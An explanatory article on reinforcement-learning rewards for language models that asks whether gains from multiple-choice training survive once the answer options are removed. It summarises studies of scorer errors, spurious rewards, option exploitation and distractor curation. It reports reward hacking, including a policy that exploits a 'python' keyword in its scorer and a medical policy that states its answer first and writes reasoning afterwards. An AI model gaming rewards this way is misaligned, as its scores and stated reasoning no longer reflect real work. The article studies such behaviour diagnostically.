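# Testing Whether Learned Rewards Hold Up When the Answer Options Are Removed

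## What a reward signal is and what a change of format tests

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then put it through post-training, which turns the text predictor into something that answers questions. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model gives each answer a number called the reward signal, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The program or model that produces the reward signal is the scorer (also called a verifier, grader, judge or reward model in research papers), and the model in training is the policy.

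Scorers are easiest to build for multiple-choice questions because a program can check whether the model chose the right letter. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), which covers training models to reason about sound, uses one reward for correct multiple-choice answers and another for following a set layout, and calls this common practice. But people who use the finished model rarely supply answer options. They ask an open question and expect a sentence, a page or a table. Testing whether a reward that worked on lettered options still works on open questions requires different experiments for the scorer and the policy.

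### From a score to a changed policy

The training algorithm has no access to the intended behaviour, meaning what the designers want the policy to do. It has only the number. A common algorithm for turning that number into an update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced. One round goes like this:

1. The current policy writes a group of answers to the same question.
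2. The scorer gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r)) / \text{std}(r)$.
4. The update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the changes small.

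*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same company's account of its reasoning model, reports using groups of 16 answers. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Because the algorithm uses only the comparison within the group, a scorer does no harm by adding the same bonus to every answer, but it does harm if it scores one answer above the others for a bad reason.

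In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a function checks whether an answer is verifiably correct and returns a fixed reward if it is, or zero if not. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, introduced the term. DeepSeek trained a first model, R1-Zero, this way on mathematics, code and logic, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

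Even a simple check makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of scorer errors, write $r^*$ for the reward the designer intends and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward the scorer emits. If the scorer accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average emitted reward is $\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*$. Subtracting the group average removes the first term, leaving the intended signal multiplied by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. With 10% false acceptances and 30% false rejections, $J$ is 0.6, so learning slows down but still moves in the right direction.

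That arithmetic assumes that the errors fall at random. If they depend on a feature the policy can add to its answers at will, such as a keyword or a layout, the policy has a shortcut to earning reward without the intended behaviour. In a controlled arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained with a clean scorer was right 85.6% of the time, while one trained with a scorer that marked wrong answers as correct when they contained the word "python" was right 0.6% of the time.

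### Where the number comes from

Checking an answer against an answer key is the oldest way to score it and takes the least compute. Running a program against test cases is a similar kind of check. Most other scorers are learned, meaning they are fitted to data or built from a language model's judgement.

A reward model fitted to preferences is trained on pairs of responses, each with a label for the better one, and outputs a single number. *DeepSeek-R1* describes 66,000 such pairs for general helpfulness. An earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair four times in random order. The team kept only pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of winners and losers so that the reward model would not just learn to prefer long text. It did not use learned scorers for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. For the same reason, it used the preference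 reward only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps in the last stage of training.

Developers can use a language model as a judge without training it further. They prompt an existing model with the question and the response, often adding a reference answer or a rubric, and use its verdict as the reward.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text, for instance to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists "whitebox probes" among the proxies that safety researchers use for properties they cannot measure directly. A probe used as a scorer may also be sensitive to format, because a model's activations when it answers with a letter may not resemble those when it writes a paragraph.

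Agreement among a policy's own answers can also serve as a reward. The policy answers the same question many times, and answers that match the majority earn the reward, without an answer key. This still requires a way to decide whether two answers match, which is trivial for option letters and hard for essays.

### One question in four formats

The demands on a scorer are easier to see with a single fact held fixed.

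| Format | What the policy receives | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which planet has the shortest day? A. Earth, B. Jupiter, C. Mercury, D. Saturn | B |
| Option-free question | Which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day? | Jupiter |
| Long explanation | Explain which planet in the Solar System has the shortest day and how astronomers measured it. | A few paragraphs: Jupiter, just under ten hours, timed from the radio emission of its magnetic field |
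| Structured output | Return a JSON record with the planet that has the shortest day and the length of that day in hours. | {"planet": "Jupiter", "day_hours": 9.9} |

With options on the page, the scorer has to find the chosen letter and compare it with the key. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) describes a base model that ends its answer with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and a trained successor that writes the same B inside a typeset box. An extractor that reads only the box marks the base model wrong. On 500 school-science questions, that extractor showed a gain of 30.6 points from training, while one that reads both styles showed a gain of 9.8 on the same outputs. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the reported multiple-choice gain outside mathematics came from this change in answer style. Almost none of the gain did in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with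 another recipe, so the size of the distortion depends heavily on the models.

Without the options, the scorer must judge whether two strings mean the same thing. If the reference answer is "Jupiter", it should accept "the planet Jupiter" but reject "Jupiter or Saturn". Rule-based checkers are unreliable at this even in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of popular checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, removed the distractors (the wrong options) from a large set of Chinese college examination questions. They found that only 60.3% of their mathematics problems, and 45.4% of questions across many subjects, had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify, so they gave the comparison to a language model that has the reference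 answer. Some questions also depend on their options. "Which of these planets has rings?" has no single answer once "these" refers to nothing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, a study of models that take audio and text, needed rules for rewriting such questions before they could test without options.

A long explanation can't be scored by matching a single string, because it can mix right and wrong claims. It might name Jupiter, for example, but then claim that Jupiter spins fast because it is close to the Sun. The scorer has to separate the claims, judge each one and weigh them. *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) does this with "nuggets", single facts that serve as the rubric for both short and long answers. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use rubrics with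 signed weights. A judge decides whether each criterion holds, and each added criterion is another chance for it to make a mistake. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that hold, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If "names Jupiter" has a weight of 5, "gives a day of about ten hours" has 3 and "says the fast spin is due to closeness to the Sun" has −4, then an explanation that names Jupiter, gives no day length and makes the false claim about the Sun earns (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125.

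Structured output needs separate checks of form and content. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates them when training a judge whose verdicts are JSON records. One reward is 1 only if the record is valid and every required field has the expected type, and another scores what the fields contain. A record with "about ten" in the hours field has the fact roughly right but fails the form check, while one with Saturn and 10.7 is well formed but wrong. If the scorer adds the two rewards, a well-formed wrong answer scores higher than a malformed wrong answer, and the policy learns correct formatting first. Under GRPO, that pressure fades once every answer in the group is well formed, because a reward that all of them share cancels out.

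### The scorer's test and the policy's test

A change of format can test either the scorer or the policy trained on it. To test whether the scorer ranks answers correctly in a new format, a researcher collects answers of known quality in that format and compares the scorer's numbers with the known quality. This requires no training. To test whether the policy shows the intended behaviour in the new format, a researcher has to train the policy, then test it in a format that training never used, with a separate grader. Papers often report one result and let the reader assume the other, but a scorer can rank answers correctly in the new format when the policy doesn't show the intended behaviour there, and vice versa.

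A scorer can do well on its own test and still produce a poor policy. Plesner and colleagues measured how well candidate judges agreed with three frontier models on medical, legal and financial tasks, then trained policies on those judges. On one medical set, GPT OSS 20B agreed with the frontier models more than Grok 4.20 did, but its policy scored 0.37 and Grok's scored 0.46. Two other judges had nearly the same agreement on the hard medical tasks (about 0.76, where 1 is perfect), but one produced a policy among the best in the comparison and the other produced a policy worse than no training. Agreement was still informative, since the weakest judges tended to produce weak policies. The frontier models are also only an approximation to the truth. The format stayed the same throughout, so changing it can only widen the gap between agreement and policy quality.

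This is partly because a scorer is tested on a fixed set of answers, while training moves the policy towards answers that were rare or absent in that set. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge, which worked without a reference answer, caught a smaller share of wrong answers as the model writing them grew stronger, falling from 0.68 to 0.17.

The opposite case, a good policy from a scorer that cannot rank, has happened repeatedly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced a result in which random rewards noticeably raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The same rewards did little for a Llama model or made it worse. The paper attributes the gain to benchmark problems in the Qwen model's earlier training data (data contamination) and adds that the tests probably understated the model's starting accuracy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026)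 gives a more general explanation, that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour the model already has and some random updates then reinforce it. Under either explanation, the improvement is not evidence that the scorer is good.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, come closer to the case of interest. They trained a policy to pick, by letter, which of two open-ended responses had been preferred. Matching letters cannot score an essay, yet the policy beat one trained with an ordinary reward model by an average of 3.29 points over seven open-ended benchmarks. However, training on letters alone made the policy's responses collapse to a very short length, and the team had to mix in a small amount of reward from the reward model to prevent it. Some of the open-ended skill may have come from that added reward.

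Much of the evidence on removing options comes from experiments whose rewards check answers against a key, and it bears only on the policy. In a typical example, Chen and colleagues use a training reward that checks whether the final answer matches the correct option, and a separate language model grades the free responses afterwards. The key cannot score a free response, so there is no ranking to test. If accuracy drops when the options are removed, the policy learned something tied to them. The drop is not evidence about whether a preference-fitted reward model, a judge or a probe would misrank free responses, so a developer who plans to use one of those has to test it directly.

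### Three claims behind a proxy

Training on an easy task in the hope of improving at a hard one is a general strategy, and Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, spell out what it assumes. They call the task that the model is meant to perform the true task and the easier substitute the training proxy. In their example the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of honesty tests that already exist. The case for such a proxy rests on three claims:

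1. The proxy and the true task are tightly coupled, so that doing well on one reliably indicates doing well on the other.
2. They stay coupled when the distribution shifts from training to deployment.
3. Performance itself carries over that shift.

Picking the right letter is a proxy for answering correctly, and moving from lettered options to open questions is a distribution shift. Reward and intended behavior are coupled on multiple-choice questions when reward goes to answers the policy reached in the intended way. That coupling survives the shift if a high reward from the scorer still indicates a good answer when the answer is a paragraph. Whether performance carries over is a separate question about the policy. If the designer never cared about multiple choice and wanted free responses all along, removing the options tests the coupling itself rather than whether it survives a shift.

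Bowkis and colleagues worry most about the initial coupling, because nobody can measure it when nobody can grade the true task. Factual questions are easier to test because they have reference answers, so a researcher can grade the free responses and see whether the proxy held. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the shift to deployment, partly because developers can keep training on deployment data. After a change of format, however, further training needs a scorer that can rank free responses, which a reward based on matching letters cannot do.

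## How answer options let a model earn reward without the intended reasoning

A reward that checks only the answer letter gives a policy 1 whether it worked out the answer, eliminated three implausible options, or guessed correctly. Most such shortcuts fail on an open-ended question, where there are no options to eliminate and a blind guess is almost never right. The more of its reward a policy earned through the options, the more its accuracy should fall when they are removed.

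### The chance of a reward for flawed reasoning

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, call a reward spurious when the policy picks the right option after flawed reasoning. Each output consists of a reasoning chain $c$ and a chosen option $a$. If $o^*$ is the correct option and $\mathcal{C}_-$ the set of flawed chains, the probability of a spurious reward is

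$$\Pr[a = o^* \mid c \in \mathcal{C}_-] \cdot \Pr[c \in \mathcal{C}_-]$$

The second factor is how often the policy reasons badly. The first is the chance that bad reasoning still ends at the right letter, and it depends on the options. Guo and colleagues model it as a mixture of guessing and something more systematic:

$$\Pr[a = o^* \mid c \in \mathcal{C}_-] = (1 - \lambda)s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

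Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of random guessing, and $s$, also between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the policy favours the right option despite its flawed reasoning. Weak distractors raise $s$ because even a policy with flawed reasoning can rule them out, while strong distractors lower it by making the policy more likely to choose a wrong option.

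The following values are invented, with $\lambda = 0.5$ throughout.

| Question | $s$ | From the pull, $(1-\lambda)s$ | From guessing, $\lambda/n$ | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, ordinary distractors | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.425 |
| Ten options, ordinary distractors | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Two options, one strong distractor | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Here, one strong distractor does as much as nine ordinary ones to prevent a model from earning reward without the intended reasoning. Extra options reduce only the guessing term, so even with a hundred ordinary options, the chance of earning reward this way would still be 0.305.

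These rewards matter because GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose the policy answers a four-option question eight times and reasons badly every time. If each attempt independently has a 0.425 chance of reward, about 99% of such groups contain both rewarded and unrewarded answers, so GRPO reinforces some flawed chains over others. On an open question that the policy never gets right, all eight answers earn zero and GRPO reinforces none of them. Luck favours no particular kind of flawed chain, so over many questions it mostly weakens the training signal, as random scorer errors do. The pull of the answer options is more dangerous because the policy can learn any habit that strengthens it.

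Guo and colleagues also estimated how common spurious rewards are. They used DeepSeek-V3.1, a large language model, to assess the answer and the reasoning in sampled responses, and people verified the results. Increasing the number of options from two to ten cut the share of spurious rewards from 24.1% to 9.5%. Better distractors, produced by a method described below, cut it from 26.0% to 11.0% on a different set of questions.

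### Training on one number of options and testing on another

If guessing were the main problem, training with more options should always help. Guo and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, most of which have ten options. They kept only the ten-option questions, using 8,004 for training and 1,413 for testing, and randomly removed wrong options to make additional versions with two, four, six and eight options. They then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, on each of the five versions and tested every trained model on all five.

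For Llama, the best policy on each test was always the one whose training questions had the same number of options. Qwen2 mostly followed the pattern. Its exceptions, on the six-option and eight-option tests, were differences of 0.7 and 1.4 points, which could be chance on 1,413 questions. Accuracy fell further as the two numbers moved apart, and fell faster when training had fewer options than the test. The extremes look like this, with a larger model that Guo and colleagues added as a check:

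| Model | Options in training | Accuracy with 2 options (%) | Accuracy with 10 options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 80.27 | 52.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 76.98 | 58.61 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 77.61 | 46.66 |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.68 | 50.07 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | untrained | 81.88 | 62.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 86.13 | 62.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 83.79 | 67.94 |

Subtracting the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy before training from its accuracy after training gives its format gain in each format. Training with two options raised accuracy by 4.25 points on two-option questions and 0.29 points on ten-option questions. Dividing the gain in the new format by the gain in the training format gives a transfer ratio of 0.07. Training with ten options raised accuracy by 5.31 points on ten-option questions and 1.91 points on two-option questions, a ratio of 0.36. Both ratios are rough, because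 ten-option questions are also harder and a 0.29-point gain could easily be due to chance. Still, most of the gain did not carry over when only the number of options changed.

Part of this may come from a habit of choosing certain letters. Guo and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly over the letters A to J and recorded which letters the models chose. After two-option training, both models chose A and B far too often, as expected, since no other letter had ever earned them a reward. After ten-option training, their choices were close to even. A letter habit can also earn extra reward within a single format if some letters are correct more often than others. If C were correct on 40% of four-option questions (an invented figure), a policy that always answered C would earn 0.4 per question instead of 0.25. Shuffling the options removes that advantage, but the policy still learns to choose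 among letters, which doesn't help on open questions.

Guo and colleagues tried two fixes. In the first, a model wrote eight extra distractors for each two-option question before training. Llama, trained with distractors it wrote itself, rose from 52.44% to 56.12% on the ten-option test, short of the 58.61% it reached with the original distractors, while Qwen2 recovered fully. The second fix mixed all five option counts in training. For both models, the mixture's average over the five tests was within half a point of the best single count, so mixing is a sensible default when the number of options on the test is unknown. Neither fix included a version with no options.

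### Better distractors

Guo and colleagues reduced every training question to the correct option and one distractor to separate the quality of distractors from their number. They defined a distractor's strength as its share of a reference model's wrong answers. If the model answers a question eight times, gets it wrong four times and picks option D in three of those, D has a strength of 0.75.

When the policy's own starting model was used to measure distractor strength, Llama scored 49.36% on the ten-option test after two-option training with the weakest distractor, 52.44% with a random one and 53.22% with the strongest. Qwen2 scored 39.87%, 46.66% and 46.98%. Weak distractors lowered accuracy considerably, but choosing the strongest barely beat choosing at random. This supports a narrower claim than Guo and colleagues' conclusion that strong distractors make even two-option training effective.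 Distractors that were hardest for DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse than random ones. Even the best two-option training was 5.4 points behind ten-option training for Llama and 3.1 behind for Qwen2, though some of each gap may be due to the different number of options in training and testing.

Weak distractors seem to hurt because the policy can eliminate them easily, and it learns nothing more from a question it always gets right. During training, the share of questions that the policy answered correctly on every attempt rose quickly, and its responses became shorter.

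The method that Guo and colleagues built on these findings, Iterative Distractor Curation, rewrites the distractors before training starts:

1. The model that will become the policy answers each question several times, which gives the strength of every distractor. Only those that attracted at least one wrong answer stay.
2. A second model writes new distractors to fill the gaps. Again, only those that fool the first model stay.
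3. Once the set is full, the second model writes a rival to the weakest distractor, and the stronger of the two stays.
4. After seven rounds, the procedure keeps the set with the most working distractors and, among equals, the one on which the first model is least accurate.

A separate check removes new distractors that mean the same as the correct answer, since the scorer would otherwise penalize right answers. It was needed for 222 of 5,000 medical questions, with pairs such as "vitamin B1" and "thiamine".

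Guo and colleagues applied the method to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and tested the policies on five medical benchmarks. Compared with the untrained models, average accuracy rose from 39.39% to 42.62% for Qwen2 and from 48.63% to 51.90% for Llama. Ordinary RLVR on the original options reached 40.89% and 49.45%, so the better distractors added 1.73 and 2.45 points. It's hard to say how stable these additional gains are, because the table of repeated runs labels its baseline as ordinary RLVR, but the baseline averages (39.33% and 48.59%) closely match the untrained models in the main comparison. In a separate experiment on law questions, curated distractors beat the originals by 2.73 points over three runs, but the test set had only about a hundred questions.

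### What finished models do with the options

Raising a policy's accuracy with better distractors doesn't show that it has stopped using the options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) measured that dependence directly by testing 27 models on 15 benchmarks. They kept the questions and correct answers fixed but varied what the model saw and when. In the usual arrangement, the model read the question and options together, reasoned, and chose a letter. In the option-free arrangement, it read only the question, reasoned, and wrote an answer. A third arrangement showed the options without the question. In a fourth, the model reasoned about the question before seeing the options.

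A raw comparison between the first two would be unfair, because a model that can't answer an open question gets a free guess when the options appear. With $k$ options, Raman and colleagues therefore define exploitation as

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

where $A_{MC}$ is accuracy with the options and $A_{FT}$ accuracy without them. Rearranged, this is $A_{MC}$ minus the score the model would get by keeping its free answers where they were right and guessing everywhere else. Take an invented model that scores 90% with four options and 60% without. Guessing on the 40% it missed would bring it to 70%, so $E$ is 20 points.

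Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the difference was even larger for reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. OpenAI's o3 was a partial exception because it scored 77.34% without options, so its gap could be at most 23 points. Nearly every model still scored higher with the options after the correction for guessing.

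Raman and colleagues examined cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. The model had worked out a slightly wrong result and picked the nearest option in only about 23% of these cases. They also found, as did Chandak and colleagues, that models beat random guessing when shown only the options. Reasoning models did so by a wider margin than the others. Their lead shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3 when a "none of the above" option was added, which sometimes replaced the right answer.

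Harder distractors did not reliably stop models from exploiting the answer options. MMLU-Pro revises an older benchmark, MMLU, by using ten options instead of four and tougher distractors. Most models found its options harder to exploit, but two models from the company Mistral exploited them more. Reasoning models exploited the MMLU-Pro options more than other models exploited the easier MMLU options. A distractor can therefore be hard for one model and still leave clues for a better one. This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, who matched distractors to one policy's mistakes and studied what that policy learned from them. They didn't test how well a model could answer from the curated options alone, so it's unknown whether their method removes the clues or only makes them harder to find.

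The 30-to-40-point gap probably overestimates exploitation. Raman and colleagues graded free answers with fixed rules for numbers and formulas, and marked an answer wrong if it gave more digits than the reference and the extra ones didn't match. They checked that the rules accepted the reference answers, but the rules may still reject correct answers written in other ways. Wrongly rejected answers lower $A_{FT}$ and look the same as exploitation. The study also covers finished models with different training histories, so it can't establish that multiple-choice rewards caused the exploitation.

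Researchers also dispute whether using the options is a fault. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options and read the reasoning behind 180 of the answers. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or inferred the missing question. On grade-school science, when a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong. The written reasoning may not reflect what the model computed, though it passed three standard checks. Balepur and colleagues have a good case that these strategies take knowledge and skill, but reconstructing a question from its options cannot help a policy that is given the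 question without any options.

### Answering first and reasoning afterwards

A model can also earn the reward with reasoning that is irrelevant to its answer. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 MedQA questions. The reward was 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for output that did not follow the required format of a thinking section and then an answer section.

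The policy first learned the format, then became wordy, then more concise. After that, its thinking sections shrank sharply and began to open with a statement such as "The correct answer is C", followed by an explanation. The reward depended only on the final letter, so an explanation written after the decision earned as much as one that led to it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to penalise the early announcement, but the policy switched to other wordings that revealed the answer just as early. Later it moved its step-by-step reasoning in front of the thinking section. By the end, most reasoning was back inside that section, but some examples still showed the shortcut.

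Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may be unique to multiple choice, because a list of candidates makes it easy for a model to name the right answer early by chance and have that habit reinforced. They had not seen reports of it in mathematics or coding. Their guess is reasonable, but they didn't check it by training a second policy on the same questions without options.

The policy matched ordinary supervised training on MedQA and beat it by about 8 points on the health questions of MMLU-Pro. Zhang, Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of reasoning that generalises. But both tests provide answer options, so the gain reflects a change in the source of the questions, not their format. The researchers acknowledge that multiple choice does not represent open-text answers, medical reports or conversations.

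### Convert the questions, keep them or mix them

The simplest remedy would be to change the scoring. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of ways to score multiple-choice tests, includes a rule from education that gives 1 for a right answer, $-1/(n-1)$ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, where $n$ is the number of options. A random guess is then worth $\frac{1}{n} - \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1} = 0$ on average. The study applies the rule only to evaluation. In training with GRPO, the rule would have an effect only if the policy could decline to answer. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so if every answer is either right or wrong, changing the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to $-1/3$, as the rule does with four options, leaves every advantage unchanged. Even if the policy can decline, flawed reasoning with the 0.425 chance of success from the invented four-option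 example is worth $0.425 - 0.575/3$, or about 0.23, which is still better than declining. The rule therefore removes the average reward for random guessing, but not the extra reward that flawed reasoning can earn when the distractors are weak. Zhang, Liu and colleagues penalised wrong answers in training with a different algorithm, and found that accuracy fell slightly and the policy revealed its answer early more often.

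Other developers remove the options before training. Guo and colleagues report that the teams behind two Chinese reasoning models, Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 and ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5, either discarded multiple-choice questions or converted them to open ones. *FEVO* (2025), a training recipe for financial models, gives the usual reason, which is that with so few possible answers a model has a considerable chance of guessing correctly without understanding. *FEVO* sometimes turns one multiple-choice question into several open ones by building them around its different options.

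Guo and colleagues object that converting multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones discards useful distractors. Experts write these wrong options to catch particular confusions, so a policy that picks one gets a penalty aimed at that confusion. Rewriting a question can also change its meaning. The argument about distractors assumes that the option a policy picks reveals its mistake. But according to the summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents its actual error. Penalizing that choice may then miss the confusion the penalty was meant to correct.

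In their medical experiments, Guo and colleagues also trained policies on three converted versions of MedQA, which allows a direct comparison of the approaches. Accuracies are percentages, and the average covers five tests, including PubMedQA.

| Training data | Qwen2-7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Qwen2-7B, PubMedQA | Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39 | 48.63 | 69.50 | 78.00 |
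| Original options | 40.89 | 49.45 | 72.50 | 77.80 |
| Options stripped from every question | 40.83 | 50.46 | 72.00 | 78.30 |
| Options stripped, unsuitable questions removed | 40.89 | 50.91 | 72.90 | 78.50 |
| Questions rewritten by a model | 40.36 | 50.49 | 71.20 | 78.80 |
| Curated distractors | 42.62 | 51.90 | 74.00 | 77.60 |

Curated distractors have the best averages, but four of the five tests are multiple-choice, which favours any policy trained with options. The converted questions did well despite this disadvantage. Llama learned more from all three converted versions than from the original options, and on MedQA's own lettered test it scored 65.20% after training without the options and 62.14% after training with them. These figures show little sign of the damage that Guo and colleagues expect from conversion. They do have evidence that curated options beat both alternatives when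 the test has options too.

PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, is the closest the study comes to an option-free test. Guo and colleagues describe it as short-answer, but the standard answers are yes, no and maybe, so the policy still chooses from a closed list. Qwen2 did best there with curated distractors. Llama did worst with them, scoring slightly below its untrained score and below all three converted versions. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the practice at short answers that Llama got from the converted versions. That is plausible, but the lead of curated distractors on the four lettered tests could likewise reflect practice at lettered questions. The Llama scores also differ by no more than 1.2 points. None of the five tests requires even a one-sentence answer, so the study can't show which kind of training is better for free responses. Showing that would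 require removing the options from the test as well, as Chen and colleagues did in their audio experiments.

Removing the answer options doesn't guarantee the intended reasoning either. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on frontier science questions, points out that a reward for the final answer is the same whether the policy derived the answer or found it by guessing candidates and checking them. Under such a reward, guessing and checking always beats giving up, with or without options. The paper offers this as a conjecture about why models take shortcuts and says that it needs a controlled training experiment. If the conjecture is correct, removing the options takes away a ready-made list of candidates, but the policy can still generate its own whenever an answer is easier to check than to derive.

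Some teams use both formats. *Lingshu* (2025), a medical model for text and images, was trained with reinforcement learning on a set of 100,000 examples, balanced between multiple-choice and open questions. Its developers converted questions whose answer was a word or phrase and limited yes-or-no questions to 5% of the set. They don't report a comparison with either format alone.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, do make that comparison, but with supervised training, in which the model imitates given answers and receives no reward. They dropped items that made no sense without their options, then wrote each of the remaining 11,842 questions as multiple choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended. Among the questions a model solved in at least one format, they measured the share it solved in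 all four. Training on multiple choice alone raised that share little and sometimes lowered it. Training on all four formats clearly raised it, and rewriting only about 30% of the questions often achieved most of the benefit. A large gap remained. With every training question in all four formats, the 9-billion-parameter GLM4 model solved 19.61% of test questions in every format, up from 12.08%.

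## What happens to training gains when the options are removed

Nearly all the tests of better distractors kept the answer options, so a policy that had learned to exploit the options could still do so. Chen and colleagues removed the options and measured how much of the training gain remained. Their models answer written questions about recordings, so they also tested the models with the recordings silenced. The policies mostly kept their gains without the sound and lost them without the options, the opposite of what would happen if they had learned to use the audio.

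### The audio experiment

The training set held 10,446 multiple-choice questions about everyday sounds, music and speech. Chen and colleagues started from two small open models, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, and trained each in four ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate the correct option.
- Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) has the starting model answer each question eight times, then teaches it to imitate the attempts that were right.
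- GRPO compares eight answers per question, here without dividing by the standard deviation.
- VCRL is GRPO with a filter that favours questions on which the eight answers are split between right and wrong.

For methods that need a reward, the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the correct option. Every run lasted 200 updates, and the team repeated each one with three random seeds.

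Every policy was tested on two audio-understanding benchmarks, MMAU and MMAR, with 1,000 questions each. The questions were presented with the real recording and with silence of the same length, in each case with and without answer options. Removing the options meant deleting the list and rewording phrases such as "which of the following" in 172 MMAU questions and 407 MMAR questions. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, then judged whether each free response meant the same as the reference answer, without access to the recording.

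Chen and colleagues also tested six published audio models trained with their developers' own recipes. The table shows some of the gains with real audio, in points, each measured against the model's own starting point. The transfer ratio is the gain without options divided by the gain with them.

| Policy | MMAU, options | MMAU, no options | Ratio | MMAR, options | MMAR, no options | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
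| Qwen2-Audio-7B, GRPO | +14.8 | +2.3 | 0.16 | +7.2 | +1.7 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, SFT | +10.7 | +1.2 | 0.11 | +6.6 | +0.9 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, GRPO | +8.0 | +1.2 | 0.15 | +3.4 | +0.6 | 0.18 |
| R1-AQA (from Qwen2-Audio-7B) | +23.4 | −0.9 | −0.04 | +17.6 | +0.4 | 0.02 |
| Audio-Reasoner (from Qwen2-Audio-7B) | +20.5 | +1.3 | 0.06 | +11.8 | +1.7 | 0.14 |
| AudioMCQ (from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B) | +5.0 | +0.1 | 0.02 | +8.3 | +1.2 | 0.14 |
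| Ke-Omni-R-7B (from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B) | +4.5 | +1.8 | 0.40 | +3.9 | +2.4 | 0.62 |
| Omni-R1 (from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B) | +4.2 | −0.2 | −0.05 | +3.1 | +1.9 | 0.61 |

The largest gains almost vanished when the options were removed. R1-AQA scored 23.4 points higher than its starting model on MMAU with the options shown, but 0.9 points lower without them.

The ratios are not precise to two decimals. With 1,000 questions and accuracy below 30%, chance moves a single score by about 1.4 points in either direction. If the 2.3-point gain from GRPO were off by 1.5 points, the true ratio could be from 0.05 to 0.26, which is still low. The ratios of 0.6 on MMAR are much less certain because the gains with options were only three or four points. Even so, they show that Chen and colleagues' claim of a sharp fall across every model and benchmark is a little too strong.

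### Points gained and errors removed

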